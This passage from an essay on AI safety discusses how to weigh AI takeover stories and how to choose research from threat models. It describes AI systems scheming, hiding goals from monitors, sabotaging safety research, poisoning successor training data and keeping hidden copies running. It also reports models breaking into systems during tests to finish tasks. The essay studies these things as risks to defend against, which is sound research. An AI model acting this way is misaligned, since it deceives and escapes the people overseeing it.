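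A historical precedent shows that something similar to the story has happened before, and a writer can't invent that. But the precedent and the story must share a cause, not just a similar plot. Hitler rose from almost nothing with the help of human followers who shared a language and a grievance, so his rise is weaker evidence about what a program could do. Precedents are also easy to cherry-pick, and the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups each had a respectable one.

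A prediction that came true is even stronger evidence for a story. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that a model would become good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, which a writer with a mistaken picture of AI would have been less likely to get right. This supports the part of the story that produced the prediction, but not the ending.

A story is easier to assess when its author says which parts are unlikely. Christiano placed his 2021 story well towards the pessimistic end of his expectations and told a critic which step he believed least. This candour is a reason to trust his account of his own views, but it doesn't make the step more plausible. Writers can also learn to make such admissions because they notice that readers reward them.

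Vivid scenes are not a good reason to believe a story, since a good novelist can write them for any plot. Fluent technical detail usually isn't one either. An exact number of processors or a plausible product name shows that the writer did some research, but readers rarely know enough to tell which details constrain the plot and which are decoration.

A villain is harder to discount, because some threat models do involve an AI that schemes. A reader can check by retelling the passage without the language of scheming. "Agent-4 plots against its makers" becomes "training rewarded research results, and the network that scored best also produces plans that keep its makers from retraining it". If the retold version still seems to follow, the mechanism is what makes the story persuasive, but if it now looks like a leap, the reader was probably relying on a familiar kind of character.

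A famous person's opinion is sometimes a good reason to take a story seriously. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts are a reason to listen to him about what AI will be able to do, but the same opinion from a famous physicist or actor adds very little.

### "It sounds like science fiction"

Dismissals of these stories deserve the same test. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, one expert was asked what was wrong with the text they had read and answered that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought the leading misconception about AI risk was that machines will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Emma Hoes also used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when she announced her study of headlines. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* objects strongly to that label, though it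 accepts her finding.

A true story about very advanced AI would almost certainly sound like science fiction, because it would describe machines doing things no machine has done. In 2019, a report that some 700 AI agents had organised an attack on another company through a secret message board would have sounded like a film, but it happened in July 2026. Many other things that sounded like films never happened, so sounding like science fiction is almost no evidence for or against a story.

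The more careful objection behind the phrase is that film-makers choose events for drama, and a writer who has seen the films may borrow those events without noticing. A machine that wakes up, resents its makers and explains its plan to the hero comes more from films than from anything known about training. A critic who finds such an element in a story should check whether the story needs it. Cotra's story doesn't need Alex to be conscious or to hate anyone, only to get more reward by seizing the computers than by doing what people want. Films may also have made such stories more persuasive, by making a robot uprising so easy to picture that it seems more likely than it should.

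One expert in the same survey gave a more useful criticism, which was that the text extended a trend on a graph without considering what might make it level off. This identifies a specific step in the argument that others can check by looking for evidence of a plateau.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* dismissed warnings about extinction as "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that they suit technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* replies that even a small chance of extinction deserves to be taken seriously, and that the journal can't have had the expertise to rule one out against scientists such as Russell. This seems right as an answer to a confident dismissal. Russell's standing shows that the worry isn't a fringe one, but it doesn't show which failure story to believe. A belief that profits technology companies may still be true, though their own statements about it deserve extra checking.

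People also dismiss stories that don't fit a theory they already hold. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow studied professional observers of world politics. Those who were strongly committed to a general theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Likewise, someone who is sure that new technology always works out may reject a failure story, and someone who is sure of doom may reject a story in which people respond in time.

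### A reader's checklist

1. How likely is the outcome by any route, and in how many of those futures does it happen this way?
2. Which cause or mechanism is new to me?
3. Do the events still follow without the scenes, the names and the villain?
4. What has really happened that shares the cause, and what has happened that counts against it?
5. Which step do the author and the critics trust least?
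6. If I reject the story, which step am I rejecting, and on what grounds?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's virus gives people cancer, and they turn to the AI for cures.

The outcome is that people come to depend on a hostile AI. A reader might think this happens in 30 of 100 futures with a hostile superintelligence, and that at most one of those 30 involves cancer. The idea that an AI could gain power by causing a problem only it can solve may be new. Without its details, the passage describes an AI that starts a health crisis and sells the treatment. This version is still coherent, and its requirements are easier to see. The plan works only if the AI can design such a virus without first testing it on people, nobody traces the virus back to the AI, and patients trust the AI's medicine.

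Protection rackets are a fair precedent for the motive, though not for the biology. None of the AI incidents of 2026 looked like this, since the models broke into systems to finish a task or pass a test. The book's reviewers worried less about the virus than about the sudden leap in ability that comes before it.

The objection "Nobody could predict those cancers without human trials" names a step in the story, unlike "A killer virus is science fiction", and a virologist could say whether it is right. If it is right, it rules out this route but not others. A reader who gets this far has some reason to think harder about AI that makes itself indispensable, but no new reason to believe that a system like Sable will exist or would want to do any of this, because the passage assumes both.

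## Choosing research with the help of stories

A reader who gives a story some weight can use it to decide what to work on, as Shah proposed, by asking how much less likely a project makes that kind of catastrophe. In practice this takes four steps:

1. List the story's events and mark each point where somebody could have changed the ending.
2. Ask what that person would have needed to know or be able to do.
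3. Ask whether research could supply it in time, and whether others would do that research anyway.
4. Repeat the exercise with other stories and see whether the same research still helps.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, machines learn to prevent reports of trouble and finally seize the sensors. Adding more cameras only postpones this ending. Using AI to check the machines' designs might help more, because people lose control when they start judging the machines by results alone. A way to get an AI to report what it knows would help people tell real warnings from false ones. The United States and China might stop the boom together if each could verify that the other had stopped.

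The third step is difficult here because Christiano expects that people in this situation would be putting a huge amount of work into alignment, with help from powerful AI, so research from years earlier might add little. He says he didn't choose the story to make early alignment work look particularly valuable. He thinks such work may be particularly valuable only if takeoff is much faster or people respond much worse. By 2026 he expected the transition to take months, so by his own reasoning early work is now more valuable. If takeoff is slow, it may be better to prepare for the boom itself. He thinks a lot depends on how well people can use AI for alignment research and how good the research community is at recognising and adopting good ideas.

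The fourth step gives a mixed result for oversight. Christiano told a reader that if people understood enough to survive this story, they would probably also understand enough to avoid treachery by a deceptive AI, though a cascade of failures might still defeat them. In the Production Web, directors give up their check-ins to save time, so better oversight tools would help only if they made the checks much faster.

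### Different stories, different work

Oversight research helps people see what they are rewarding, so it is more useful against outer misalignment than against bad generalisation. The agent that ignored the moved coin had always received the right reward during training, so a perfect overseer would have found nothing to correct. Interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, might have shown which goal the agent had learned. Adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that bring out bad behaviour, would have involved moving the coin. Both are harder with an AI that hides its goal, since it may recognise the test.

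Cotra's story also suggests that developers could reward a model for how it does a task and not only for its results, an option that *Threat Model Literature Review* lists among the measures she thinks researchers have neglected. If graders approve only steps they understand, a brilliant plan that nobody can follow gets no reward. But a model trained this way might also achieve less, and a company racing its competitors may not accept that.

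In the Production Web, a safer training method at one company changes very little. People could change the ending where agreements fail, both between boards that all wish the others would slow down and between governments that undercut each other's rules. Useful research, much of it work for lawyers and economists, would examine what regulators can measure, how countries can verify that others are complying, and how automated companies might strike bargains.

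In a 2022 review, a DeepMind team judged threat models as sources of research projects. They criticized Carlsmith's report for lacking a development model, which makes it hard to derive concrete research questions, but thought its argument had held up over time. They praised Ngo's account for describing a specific deep learning system that people can study in experiments, but warned that its details could become outdated. The details that suggest experiments are often the ones that go out of date, so a story can't easily both last and suggest many projects.

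### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher is choosing between three directions. They think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from machines that fool their overseers, 5 per cent from an AI that hides a wrong goal, and 5 per cent from competition. They count each possible future under only one story. They then guess how much one more team would reduce each of these chances over several years. The benefit of a direction is

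*p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + *p*₃*r*₃

where *p* is the chance of a story and *r* is the fraction by which the work reduces it.

| Direction | Reduction in overseer story (10%) | Reduction in hidden-goal story (5%) | Reduction in competition story (5%) | Benefit in percentage points | Benefit if competition is at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better oversight | 10% | 4% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Interpretability and adversarial training | 4% | 12% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
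| Coordination and regulation | 2% | 2% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Oversight ranks first. But if the researcher raises the estimate for the competition story from 5 to 10 per cent and changes nothing else, coordination moves from last place to first, overtaking oversight at 9 per cent. If they instead raise the estimate for the hidden-goal story above 7.5 per cent, interpretability ranks first.

Few people can reliably tell a 5 per cent chance from a 9 per cent one. Guesses about how much research would help are at least as unreliable. If better oversight reduced the chance of the first story by 7 per cent instead of 10, its benefit would fall to 0.9 and interpretability would rank first.

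However, the ranking changes so easily because the options are close, which also means that a wrong choice loses little benefit. Suppose the researcher thinks that 5 and 10 per cent are equally likely to be the right figure for competition. Oversight is still the best choice, with a benefit of 1.2 against an average of 1.05 for coordination. If they could learn the right figure before choosing, they would get 1.2 half the time and 1.3 the other half, for an average of 1.25, which is a gain of only 0.05 points.

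Shah made a similar point when he compared work on alignment with work on coordination. He guessed that alignment was the better choice for technical researchers, but that which subject interested a person more mattered more than this difference. In the illustration, someone who would get 50% more done on coordination would raise its benefit from 0.8 to 1.2, the same as for oversight.

The sum also does not account for futures that escape one catastrophe but end in another. For example, companies with good oversight tools may keep competing until nobody uses the tools. A more careful estimate would count only the rescued futures that then go well. For this, the researcher has to judge how likely each story is once people have solved the problem in the others.

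### Google DeepMind's plan

*DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects posts in which the team describes its fears and its plans. One post considers how existing alignment techniques would fare if AI made the leap in ability that Soares describes. In 2025, Shah and colleagues published a much fuller plan.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" divides the ways AI could cause severe harm into four areas, by the kind of remedy that would help. In *misuse*, a person tells the AI to do harm. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. *Mistakes* are harms the AI causes without knowing it, as when an agent that runs a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* come from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, so changing one person's behaviour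 or fixing one system would not have prevented the harm.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should work on them about as well as it works on human error. They leave out structural risks because each one tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. The Production Web and *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore fall mostly outside the plan. It is reasonable for a company's technical staff to leave that work to others, but the omission does not show how likely those stories are.

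The plan also does not cover the most extreme stories, such as the one about Sable. It prepares for AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new dangers of superintelligence for later.

Shah and colleagues show how each assumption about AI development leads to a choice of work. They see nothing that would stop AI at human level, so they plan to have AI help humans with supervision. They also think automated research could speed up progress so much that people have very little time to react, so AI may have to take on more of the safety work too. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes handing over safety work more urgent than it looked in 2025.

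Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model by improving oversight and working out which situations the training has to cover. In case that fails, they also restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does. Shah and colleagues caution against training the model on the monitor's verdicts, because it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Cotra's story contains the same warning.

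Some people doubt that these areas are the right ones. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) noticed that speakers at a conference disagreed about how many types of AI risk there were, but all included misuse and misalignment. He proposed dropping the distinction between those two. Christiano's 2026 account shows why the distinction can be awkward, because its misaligned AI recruits human allies. Shah and colleagues accept that real cases will mix the areas. If a criminal helped a misaligned AI escape, Shah and colleagues would mostly combine the safeguards against misuse and misalignment.

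### Thresholds and tests

Companies also use threat models to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of some ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards.

According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define each threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. They test new models for those abilities and set an alert level that should give them notice before a model reaches the threshold. Before releasing a model that has reached it, they have to show that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

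Google added misalignment to this system gradually. The first version of the framework dealt mainly with misuse, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced an initial approach to deceptive alignment in February of that year. In the third version, from September 2025, Google still called its misalignment levels exploratory and set no rules for what risk was acceptable at those levels. In April 2026 it added a level for stealth and situational awareness that has such rules.

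*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* turns a story about a scheming AI into tests. To scheme successfully, a model has to work out what situation it is in and get around the people and programs watching it, so the researchers wrote tasks for both abilities. A model that fails them very likely can't scheme successfully when in use, and the researchers made this argument for what were then the latest Gemini models. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on what a model wants, which is hard to find out. Once models pass the tests, the argument no longer works, and a company needs good evidence about the model's goals or the company's safeguards.

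In October 2026, Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on its most powerful model. The report's section on loss of control sets out threat models before it gives test results. Google had already decided to withhold the model from the public for the time being because of safety concerns, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports.

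Anthropic made a similar move from misuse towards misalignment. In October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial report on the risk of misaligned behaviour by the company's models, as practice for obligations that might come later. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threat models. One is sabotage, in which an AI with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The others are automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production.

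Anthropic prioritizes research on sabotage by AI models, concentrating on cases that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It considers such an impact very unlikely if models are unreliable at complex work and people review everything they do, but highly plausible if models work like senior engineers with hardly any supervision. Another reason for the priority is that Anthropic expects early work on sabotage to give it practice with the kinds of problems that come next.

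Anthropic then divides sabotage into eight pathways. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research or tamper with the training data of later models. Another pathway is a hidden copy that keeps running inside the company, like the operation Cotra fears. METR (2026), which reviewed the sabotage analysis in March, notes that Anthropic lists the factors that make each pathway less likely and estimates how strong each factor is. This is more useful to an engineer than one overall probability because it shows which weak factors to work on.

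Outside checks on these documents have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August edition in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument but can't check the evidence behind it. Anthropic has since promised other evaluators much more access.

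Thresholds suit stories in which one model becomes dangerous when it gains a new ability, but they are a poor fit for stories about competition. In the Production Web, for example, the firms become dangerous because of how much of the economy they run and how they depend on each other, so a test of any single model could miss the danger entirely. Google concedes a related point, that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

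### Funders and threat models

Funders pay people to examine failure stories as well as to prevent the failures they describe. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Carlsmith's report and the superforecasters' estimates, also ran a contest for essays on how AI might develop and how dangerous it would be. In one entry, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argued that the most discussed route to takeover would hardly ever arise unless somebody tried to cause it.

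In the illustration, a funder who accepted this would give the hidden-goal story a probability of at most 1 per cent. Interpretability and adversarial training would then fall from second place to last, with a benefit of about 0.5, compared with 0.7 for coordination and 1.0 for oversight. An essay that changed a funder's mind could therefore redirect a lot of money, which is a good reason to fund arguments on both sides.

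The Global Priorities Institute, a research institute rather than a funder, invited work on threat models in its research agenda and gave Bostrom's, Cotra's, Ngo's and Carlsmith's as examples. All four are mainly about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Applicants who follow such a list will tend to write another story of that kind, even though the agenda also mentions dictatorship built on AI.

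### How the choice goes wrong

People tend to prepare for the most vivid story. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group in April 2026, headlines focused on what criminals could do with its hacking skills. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argued that policymakers should also ask what such a model would do by itself when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and weakly enforced limits. Within three months, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real systems during tests without being told to. Criminal misuse is still a real danger, but it was easier to imagine, which is a poor guide to how much attention each danger deserved.

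Researchers may also fit the story to work they are already doing. A team with a new tool for inspecting networks will find it natural to write about an AI whose plan shows up clearly inside its network. One sign of this is a story with much more detail about the steps where the tool helps than about the others. Christiano at least tells readers that he wrote his 2021 story partly because he cares about outer misalignment in particular, and partly because a story without deception is simpler. A team can test itself by asking an outsider to write a story in which the project succeeds completely and the catastrophe happens anyway. This is close to the breaker's job in ARC's game.

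Companies face this temptation too, since they choose the threat models that others will judge them by. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has to defend the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that its pathways cover most of the danger. One reader thought the defence amounted to saying that Anthropic had tried hard to think of other pathways. Stating the claim is still better than leaving it implicit, because critics can refute it by describing a pathway that Anthropic missed.

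Finally, people keep using a development model after it has stopped being true. The classic case is work on making utility maximisers "optimise mildly", but a threat model can go out of date much faster. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, largely because its best model was far from able to automate research fully. In May, METR (2026) objected that AI could speed research up substantially well before that point, and that this could be dangerous as well. By August Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research. Its tests had gone out of date too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests of this ability. By November METR had found that AI was speeding research up substantially at Anthropic, although people were still running the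 research.

A team can guard against this by listing each project with the assumption about AI development that justifies it and a date for checking whether that assumption still holds. Shah and colleagues' list of assumptions and implications would work well for this.

### Work that needs no particular story

Some work helps in many stories. Better computer security makes it harder for a rival state to steal a model and for the model to escape. Monitoring can limit the damage whether a model is scheming or just goes too far to finish a task. If such work reduced the chance of every story in the illustration by 6 per cent, its benefit would be 1.2 points, the same as for better oversight. Moving probability from one story to another wouldn't change that benefit as long as the total stayed at 20 per cent, so this work is a good choice for anyone who doubts the probabilities they have given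 to individual stories.

The incidents of 2026 strengthen this case, because routine checking would have prevented more of the trouble than a better story. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins by the company's models partly to a failure of operational security. It also cites motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, both of which the company had already seen in earlier models. A careful engineer could have found the configuration mistake, whatever their views on AI takeover. The August report also disclosed a gap in one of Anthropic's automated filters that the company had failed to notice for eleven months.

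But work that looks general often depends on a story that nobody has written down. Monitoring works only if a person or another AI can recognise a harmful action, and in Christiano's 2021 story they eventually can't. In the Production Web, the harm comes from millions of ordinary transactions, none of which a monitor would flag. If the general work in the illustration did nothing against competition, its benefit would fall to 0.9, and both oversight and interpretability would be better choices.
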